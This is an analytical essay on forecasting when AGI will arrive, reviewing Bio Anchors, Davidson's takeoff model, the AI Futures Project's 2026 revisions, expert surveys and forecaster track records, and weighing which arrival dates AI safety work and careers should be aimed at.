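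| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
| None of these | Training needs more than any anchor | 10% | |

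The "horizon" is the amount of experience a network needs before the training procedure can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For predicting text, one word is enough. For planning a long project, it might take months. Training compute is then a product of three numbers:

compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumed about 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience. The middle of the medium range is about 3 × 10⁴ seconds of experience per example, or between eight and nine hours. Her median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP therefore implies about 10¹⁴ examples. If half a minute per example were enough, the total compute would be about a thousand times smaller.

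For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's computation by about 1,000, because engineers' designs usually start much less efficient than nature's. Byrnes would reject that penalty. His brain-like system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, half a million times less than Cotra's median for this anchor. She assigned no probability to amounts that small being enough with 2020 methods, because DeepMind had already used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, and a company would presumably have noticed if that were enough.

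According to Epoch AI, her main assumptions about affordability are that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years and that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumes that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5× a year.

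The 10% in the last row of the table is Cotra's allowance for being wrong about deep learning. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. If none of the anchors is high enough, her model gives transformative AI no chance of arriving this century. In the notation of the earlier mixture, with *t* no later than 2100:

*P*(by *t*) = 0.90 × *P*(affordable by *t*, given that some anchor is right) + 0.10 × 0

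The model gives a probability of about 47% for 2050. Raising the chance of failure from 10% to 25% would lower it to 47 × 0.75/0.90, or 39%. More doubt about the method can only move this forecast later, because the model includes no other route to AGI. Epoch AI reports that Cotra thought the model's probability for later dates was too low, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

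### What the model got wrong

In 2025, John Crox compared the model's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. The actual figure combines 3.6× from compute with 3.0× from algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed only about 1.3× from algorithmic progress, and this underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

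The growth rate of effective compute has a large effect on forecast dates. The biggest training run of 2020 used around 10²³ FLOP, so a model that needs 10³³ FLOP requires ten orders of magnitude more. Effective compute takes 10/log₁₀(3.6), or 18 years, to grow that much at 3.6× a year, and just under 10 years at 10.7×.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to grow by ten orders of magnitude |
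|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 25 |
| 3.6× | Cotra's assumption, as Astral Codex Ten reports it | 18 |
| 6.5× | Actual compute, with algorithmic progress of 1.8× | 12 |
| 10.7× | Actual compute, with algorithmic progress of 3× | 10 |
| 36× | Actual compute, with algorithmic progress of 10× | 6 |

Removing the transformer's growing lead over older networks reduces the 3× estimate to 1.8×, while 10× is Epoch AI's best guess for 2026. Cotra's assumption was too low whichever estimate is right.

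She had based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's work on image classifiers, then lowered it because she reasoned that researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on the broad abilities a transformative model needs. She also warned that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one. In Astral Codex Ten's view, the source misled her because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find.

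### Whether the method was sound

Astral Codex Ten treats this history as encouraging for forecasters, because correcting the growth rates is enough to turn a forecast for the 2050s into one that looks sensible in 2026. Yudkowsky considered the method itself unsound, partly because he saw no reason to trust the anchors.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. At 10⁴ operations a second each, over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations. It is hard to see why the number of worms should affect how much compute an engineer needs, and averaging this estimate with others cancels out their errors only if each one has some connection to the answer.

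Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if you keep only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This is a good defence of the result but not of the method, because it means that the other anchors contributed little except an appearance of thoroughness, and that the forecast depends on one guess about one kind of network.

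The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in the anchor shifts the forecast date. If the anchor is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by more than five years when effective compute grows 3.6× a year, but by just under three years when it grows 10.7×. No growth rate helps if a network of the 2020 type would fall short of AGI however much compute it received.

The agreement between the corrected model and current opinion is weak evidence for either, because many people formed that opinion after looking at the same trends in compute. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the predicted date. But events have confirmed an assumption that many people doubted in 2020, that more compute would keep producing more capable models.

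The original range of dates was also too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, attributed this to the model's use of single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had entered 1.3× as the middle of a wide range, the model would have given more weight to early dates, and readers would have seen how much the forecast depended on that number.

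### Davidson's revision

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors to include AI's own contribution to AI research. His model links effective compute to the share of human tasks that AI can do, weighted by economic value. As that share rises, AI attracts more investment and does more of the research, so effective compute grows faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them. Including AI's contribution to research moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

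Astral Codex Ten says the same model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates. Crox's own report, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), gives different details. It starts from a version of the model that predicted full automation of the economy around 2040, and makes two changes.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
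| Less effective compute needed for full automation | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over Crox's scenarios | 2030 |

Only about half of the shift therefore comes from measured growth rates. The rest comes from a judgement that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude between 1% automation and 100%, so a higher starting point brings the end closer. Crox's estimate cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², and Crox admits that it is hard to ground in evidence. (Crox's growth rates also differ from the ones Astral Codex Ten reports, at about 2.5× assumed and 12× actual.)

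Crox's aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, is now almost certain to fail, although full automation of the economy includes physical work and is therefore a higher bar than AGI. The central scenario has been too slow in at least one respect. It has AI barely speeding up overall progress until 2028, but METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's pace of progress had already doubled by October 2026.

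Crox also provides a conservative scenario for readers who think deep learning will "hit a wall". In it, compute and algorithms improve much more slowly and full automation takes 10³⁵ FLOP, but AI still automates nearly everything by about 2036. The scenario is useful for someone who thinks LLMs need more compute than expected. It does not cover the possibility that they need an idea nobody has had yet, because automation in the model rises smoothly with effective compute and reaches 100% at some finite amount.

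### The AI Futures Project in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The forecasts cover the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (the group's strongest version of AGI). The Automated Coder, the earliest of these milestones, arrives when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

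These are the authors' median dates for an Automated Coder. The August figures assume no deliberate slowdown.

| | Before April | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | | | January 2029 |

In April the main evidence was METR's time horizon for software tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added new models and an improved version of METR's measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

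By a rough calculation, these two changes make the forecast date about two years earlier. In April 2026, the 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. Reaching three years of work, or around 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings. At 5.5 months each, they would take 66 months, until late 2031. Reaching one year of work takes 10.4 doublings, which at 4 months each would take 41 months, until autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's own dates were earlier because he expected the doublings to speed up. Nobody has a reliable way to determine what horizon is enough, so part of the forecast changed because of a new opinion about one model.

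In August the group acknowledged this weakness. It was not even clear that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months, and 20× for an Automated Coder:

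(20 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months

This gives May 2028. The lowest estimate of the current uplift was METR's 1.04 to 1.2×, which METR thought too low, and the highest was the 4× that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Starting from 1.2× would move the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4× to autumn 2027. A doubling time of ten months would move it to early 2030.

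All three measures gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But all three track how useful current LLMs are, mostly for programming, so if LLMs stopped improving before reaching AGI, the three forecasts would all be wrong.

The November revision instead rested mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied, by the group's calculation, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues had published their August forecasts less than three months earlier, and even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%. The forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

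They checked the new date in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI has automated give late 2027. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, but it is later if the histories must also match the smaller acceleration of May 2026.

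Keeping only the matching histories is a legitimate way to use new evidence if the model is basically right. Here it means relying on the few histories to which the model gave very low probability. A result that unlikely could instead mean that the model is wrong somewhere. The authors looked for a mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion. METR would also not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3×. In that case, AI's share would be about 1.2×, the figure the group used for May, and the result would probably be much less surprising.

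None of the three revisions has a separate term for the possibility that present methods fail. The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, as Bio Anchors did for a transformative model, and the forecasters use their own judgement to account for doubts about LLMs. Those doubts affect the late tails of their forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030. The corresponding date was 2050 for Halstead and 2070 for Lifland, so people using the same model can evidently differ by 40 years about the slow cases.

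Anyone who uses the November forecast for AGI should adjust it for the chance that present methods won't suffice. For example, someone who accepts a 50% chance of AGI before 2028 if present methods suffice, and thinks there is a 60% chance that they do, gets 30%, plus whatever small chance she gives to other methods producing AGI by then.

### What AI researchers said in 2025

Critics of short timelines often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers, chaired by AAAI's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, worked on the report from summer 2024 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

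The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them from universities and 19% from companies. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" when asked whether scaling current approaches would achieve AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the panel's own reasons for doubt, which were poor long-term planning and the lack of continual learning and of memory for particular events.

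That answer contains no date. Three researchers could all have ticked "very unlikely", one because she expects a better training method by 2029, another because he expects one in the 2060s, and the third because she thinks AGI is impossible. The 76% is also a share of respondents, not a probability. The survey helps set the weight on present methods in the mixture, but it gives no information about how fast the other paths are.

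Suppose a forecaster defers to the majority and gives present methods a weight of only 20%, with the remaining 80% split between the other two paths in the same proportion as before. With the original chances of AGI by 2032 on each path, she gets

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.56 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.324

or about 32%. If she thinks the other paths are slow, with chances of 5% and 2%, the total is about 15%. Both results fit the same survey answer.

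The word "scaling" creates another problem. A respondent could answer "unlikely" because she thinks larger models alone will fail, even if she thinks larger models with better memory and more practice would succeed. By the definitions used here, she still expects AGI from present methods. The respondents also answered before most of the past two years' progress in mathematics and programming, and some have presumably changed their minds.

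### What the LEAP panel said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute did ask for a date. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May.

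The panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave a year, on the assumption that this happens. AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- in every occupation that is not mainly physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
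- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 as the experts' median for AGI, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% only around 2057. (This is rough, because it combines medians from different questions.)

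On the other hand, the milestone would probably come some time after AGI. The system has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation, including those hardest for AI. A company also has to sell it at a moderate price, so an AGI that a laboratory kept for its own research would not count. A majority of the panel then has to agree that the system qualifies.

The experts' shorter-term answers suggest that they still expected slow progress. Their median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected this in 2028.

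### How forecasters have scored

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and what they predicted would happen within six months mostly happened within six to 18 months.

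| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
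| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | No |

The mathematics forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, was wrong by 28 years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. For programming, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted a score of only 14% in 2026.

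Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores. At low scores, progress tends to be exponential, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a test with very low scores may be only a few doublings from the steep part of its curve.

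Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found a much better record over one year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, but AI scored 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 points too low. They still tended to underestimate progress, but only moderately. Todd's scoring covers a longer period and includes AI's 2026 results in mathematics, which surprised nearly everyone.

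### Whether past underestimates justify earlier dates

A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to move her forecast earlier should move it now, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests she is reacting too slowly. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. That record looks more like overreaction in both directions than a steady bias.

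A correction should also take into account what the forecaster has already fixed. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If he shortened his timeline again because of the misses of early 2025, he would be correcting for the same mistakes twice. The LEAP experts have a better reason to revise their forecasts, since by the time the survey closed in May, AI had almost reached the level they forecast for December.

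Forecasters at the fast end may need the opposite correction. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event forecast to be 12 months away would take 13 to 17 months. This correction may already be out of date, because by November the speed-up they attribute to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Forecasters greatly underestimated benchmark scores, mathematics and revenue. Forecasts of GDP and employment held up, and these depend on AI doing whole jobs, including the parts that are hard to check. The lack of an economic effect does not show that AI could not do the work, because companies can be slow to adopt a system that is already good enough. Still, a forecaster who was wrong by decades about when AI could prove theorems is not necessarily as wrong about when it could manage a hospital.

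In the running example, the underestimates are mainly a reason to raise the chance of AGI by 2032 if present methods are the path to it. Raising that chance from 60% to 75% would move the original forecaster's overall estimate from 43% to 50%. Someone who shares the AAAI majority's doubts and gives present methods a weight of 20% would move only from 32% to 35%. Todd scored forecasts of how quickly LLMs would improve, and he could not have scored forecasts of how soon a replacement for them will appear.

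## Which arrival dates safety work should be aimed at

The most likely arrival date for AGI is not always the best one to prepare for. A researcher who thinks 2035 more likely than 2027 might still do more good by preparing for 2027, if hardly anyone else would be ready and her work would make a bigger difference. For work meant to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from people, the comparison has three parts:

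value of aiming at a date = *P*(AGI arrives then) × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The last two factors together are the leverage of the work at that date. Forecasts only supply the first.

### Early dates and late ones

If AGI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them matters more. Many governments and donors that ignore the problem today will probably be helping by 2035. An early arrival is probably also riskier, because AI would be improving faster at the time. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, which works less well when each generation is far ahead of the last. An early arrival is also easier to plan for. Researchers have a good idea of who would build AGI in 2027, with which methods and under which president, but almost no idea for 2045.

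The order of the dates also matters, because researchers can still prepare for the later date after the earlier one has passed. Suppose 500 safety researchers think AGI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, all 500 can spend the second decade on the later date. To give both dates the same amount of work, they would therefore have to spend the whole first decade on the earlier one. This example leaves out work that needs the full twenty years, such as building up a community of safety researchers in China.

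The main argument for aiming at later dates is that resources have time to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, considers the growth of effective altruism, a movement that provides much of the money and staff for AI safety and has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, the movement's resources would multiply by between 2.1 and 6 from 2027 to 2035, and it would have eight more years of research to guide their use. But other people's resources would grow too, making the movement's own contribution less necessary.

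Higher risk doesn't always mean higher leverage. This table shows the effect of work that doubles the odds of avoiding a takeover.

| Chance of avoiding takeover without the work | With the work | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

Safety work achieves most when the outcome is in doubt. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from an unusually early AGI, and should prepare for that. But if an early AGI would almost certainly take over, it makes more sense to aim at later dates, when people have a better chance of preventing a takeover. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists both arguments. Two people with the same AGI forecast can therefore choose different dates because they disagree about the risk of takeover.

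### Forethought's three scenarios

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research without human help. This milestone would probably come somewhat before AGI.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Very likely a current American front-runner | Probably American, but perhaps a newer company, a government project or China | The US and China about equally likely |
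| The world at the time | Much like today, with little use of AI outside software | AI has spread through the economy for a decade, perhaps after a slump in AI | AI has long been part of everyday life |
| Progress after automation | Rapid, mostly from better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

They then distinguish two ways of doing good. Preventing an AI takeover is worth the reduction in its probability times the value of the future without one. Improving that future in other ways is worth the size of the improvement times the chance that no takeover happens. The second kind includes stopping a small group from using AI to seize power and protecting public debate from AI-generated propaganda.

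Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is less likely if AGI comes later. They don't know whether a later arrival would make the future easier or harder to improve, so they tentatively suggest that people working to improve the future if there is no takeover aim at about 2045. For illustration, if the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% with AGI in 2027 and 85% with AGI in 2045, the same improvement would be worth about 1.4 times as much in the 2045 case.

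That advice leaves out the first factor in the formula, the probability of each case, as the note says. A forecaster who gives the 2027 case 0.4 and the 2045 case 0.1 gets 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24 for the early date and 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 for the late one. She should aim at 2045 only if she could improve the future almost three times as much in that case.

For the first kind of work, Taylor and MacAskill had to estimate how good the future would be without a takeover. They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, which requires four things to go right. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier things having gone right. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

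| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything: avoided | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: avoided | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People think well about their values and can cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
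| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's figures make the future worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case (0.27/0.21), and MacAskill's make it worth 1.54 times as much (0.068/0.044). MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about every date, mostly because he doubts that people with good enough values will have power, but only the ratio affects the choice of date.

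Taylor's first row shows why the middle date comes out ahead. One country might gain such a lead in AI that no other could resist it. For 2027, she gives this an 85% chance of being the US, with a 22% risk of a coup there, and a 10% chance of being China, with a 50% risk that a handful of people end up in control:

0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.237

That leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. For 2035, the risk is 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.205. The American part falls from 19 percentage points to about 6 because slower progress gives institutions more time to react, while the Chinese part rises from 5 to 15.

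One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the US would lose its lead. Taylor and MacAskill's reasons are that Chinese companies would have longer to catch up, that China might make its own advanced chips by then, and that a later intelligence explosion would depend more on industrial production. These reasons are plausible, but the sizes of the effects are guesses. If China's chance stayed at 10% in 2035 and nothing else changed, Taylor's ratio would rise to about 1.5, so doubts that the US would lose its lead make 2035 look better than 2027.

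The numbers for 2045 are less reliable. Taylor's four figures for that date multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. Using 0.16 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75.

Forethought calls the exercise rough, and Taylor describes several of her inputs as "illegible guesses". Both had expected the future to be better the later AGI arrived, but changed their minds while working through the numbers. They say that a slightly different model, or the same model on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable case. Neither 1.29 nor 1.54 is precise enough to settle a close decision, but the reason for including the value of the future still holds.

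### Adding the probabilities

Consider a forecaster who gives the 2027 case a probability of 0.4 and the 2035 case 0.3, with the rest on other dates. Let the future be worth 1 in the 2027 case, and let *R* be the reduction in takeover risk that her work would achieve in each case. By Taylor's ratio, the two dates are equally good targets when

0.4 × *R*₂₀₂₇ × 1 = 0.3 × *R*₂₀₃₅ × 1.29

so *R*₂₀₂₇ must be 0.387/0.4, or about 0.97 times *R*₂₀₃₅. By MacAskill's ratio, it must be 0.462/0.4, or about 1.16 times. If her work would reduce the risk equally at either date, she should therefore aim at 2027 by Taylor's ratio, though only just, and at 2035 by MacAskill's. If the two cases were equally likely, she would need 1.29 or 1.54 times the risk reduction to justify the early date.

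The result changes much more with the forecast than with the choice between the two authors' ratios.

| Probability of the 2027 case | Probability of the 2035 case | Risk reduction needed in 2027, as a multiple of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 to 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.97 to 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 to 4.6 |

Taylor and MacAskill don't estimate the risk reduction, but they argue that it depends on what someone can contribute. People who already know the field and can start at once should do enough extra good if AGI arrives early to justify aiming at that case. They expect the opposite for money, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, so a funder could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. They therefore advise researchers to aim at the early end of a range from two to ten years, and funders at the later end, closer to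 2035.

### What the late-2026 forecasts change

The note, published in January 2026, uses a milestone similar to the Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues now expect in 2027. For anyone who accepts their November forecast, the rows near the top of the table apply, and early work is the better choice if it is at least about half as effective as later work. The rows near the bottom still apply for anyone who agrees with the LEAP experts, whose median for AGI was 2050.

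But how much safety work can reduce the risk has also changed. In January, people aiming at the end of 2027 had almost two years. In December they have less than thirteen months, so an eighteen-month project that produces nothing until it is finished can no longer help if AGI arrives then. The new forecasts are therefore a strong reason for a company's safety staff to concentrate on the coming year, but a much weaker reason for a newcomer who would need most of that year to learn the field.

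The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas Lifland and colleagues themselves call for a pause, or at least a much slower pace. They argue that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. The formula treats the probability of each date as fixed, so it misses the value of changing it. Take Taylor's ratio and suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% in the 2027 case and 75% in the 2035 case. Moving one percentage point of probability from the first to the second would then add

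0.01 × (0.75 × 1.29 − 0.60 × 1) = 0.0037

In the example with a 0.4 probability for 2027, cutting takeover risk in that case by one percentage point would add 0.4 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.004, about the same. By these numbers, a campaign that makes a slowdown slightly more likely can be as valuable as successful technical research. The estimate may overstate the value of delay. Taylor and MacAskill expect a later AGI to be safer partly because a long wait would suggest that AI is hard to improve. A treaty that postponed AGI would not make AI harder to improve.

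### One target date or many

Delaney thinks the arguments for aiming at early dates are a little stronger. He suggests planning for the 30th percentile of a timeline, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of having arrived. For the Metaculus forecast of "general" AI, that is roughly the second half of 2028, about two years before the median. For the LEAP experts, counting their doubts that AGI will arrive this century, it is the mid-2040s, more than a decade before the median. The rule is a useful correction for people who plan only for their median, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between forecasters. Delaney calls it very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their effect across all dates.

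In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around one date. He thinks governments and universities do far too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI safety may prepare for one too much. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may be in the lead, unemployment may have changed public opinion, and a different president will be in office. People should therefore be wary of compromising their values to please whoever is in charge today. They should also avoid statements that would discredit them if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2028.

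Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after she accounts for timelines. Both estimates depend on his forecast. If a writer gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, her book would lose at least half its value, and many more of her long projects would become worse than her second choice.

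One reader agreed with Ord about broad timelines but still thought most people should focus on early dates, because work aimed at them usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at late dates helps less if AGI comes early. For example, a monitoring system for the AI of 2027 could be improved for years afterwards, but a plan to influence ministers in 2035 by recruiting today's schoolchildren would be no use in 2027. This seems the best argument for leaning early, since it doesn't depend on being sure about leverage. However, some work for late dates has to start now, which weakens the argument, and Forethought notes that putting such work off sometimes has drawbacks.

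AGI's arrival may also be the wrong event to plan around, because people will make important decisions about how to control AI, and what to use it for, both before and after AGI arrives. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 50% chance that AI would do all AI research by March 2031. But he put about 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. On this view, a career that peaks in 2035 could still matter even if AGI arrives in 2031, provided people keep enough control for their decisions to have an effect.

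Some safety work is useful for a wide range of arrival dates, which makes choosing one less important. Delaney thinks policy work with the US government matters for almost any date. He expects policy work inside AI companies to be useful even for very early dates, and policy work in China or in middle-sized powers to matter more for later ones. Campaigners for a pause make a similar claim about their work, since they would demand the same thing whether AGI is two years away or ten. Even they need some view of the date, though, because it affects which politicians they should try to persuade.

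### A researcher's next project

A project that helps at several dates should get credit for all of them:

value of a project = Σ *P*(date) × risk reduction at that date × value of the future in that case

A researcher has to choose between two projects. The first, a way of monitoring current AI agents, would take six months and cut takeover risk by one unit in the 2027 case. The second, three years of theoretical work, would not reduce the risk in the 2027 case but would cut it by 1.2 units in the 2035 case. With probabilities of 0.4 for 2027 and 0.3 for 2035, and Taylor's ratio of 1.29, the first project is worth 0.4 and the second 0.3 × 1.2 × 1.29 = 0.46, so the theoretical work is worth more.

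That calculation assumes that the monitoring method would be useless by 2035. If it kept half its effect, it would be worth another 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.29 = 0.19, and its total of 0.59 would make it clearly better. It needs to keep only about a sixth of its effect to match the alternative. How much it keeps depends partly on whether AGI is still an LLM by then.

A researcher should also ask who else could do each project. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival dates, even if their forecasts match everyone else's, because almost nobody else could act in time. A university theorist with no access to the companies' models has less to offer in 2027, so a three-year project may be a better use of her time unless she can join people who do have access. For early dates, Forethought favours detailed plans that use techniques available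 now.

### A student's degree

A student could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027 or take a junior policy job right away. She expects the degree to make her 40% more effective each year from graduation until 2036, when the rest of her experience will count for more.

If she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, the two options tie, because the job gives her seven years of work and the degree gives her the equivalent of 5 × 1.4 = 7. With Greenblatt's figures for the importance of decisions up to 2036, the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 compared with 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for the job.

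These figures don't account for leverage. If few people are working on the problem in the early years, her work might do three times as much good before 2029 as in 2029 to 2036, and only a third as much after 2036. These weights are crude guesses, adapted from a grant-maker's internal survey on a slightly different question.

| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
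| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Now the job scores 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 and the degree scores 1.4 × 43, or about 60. The degree would have to roughly double her effectiveness to match the job.

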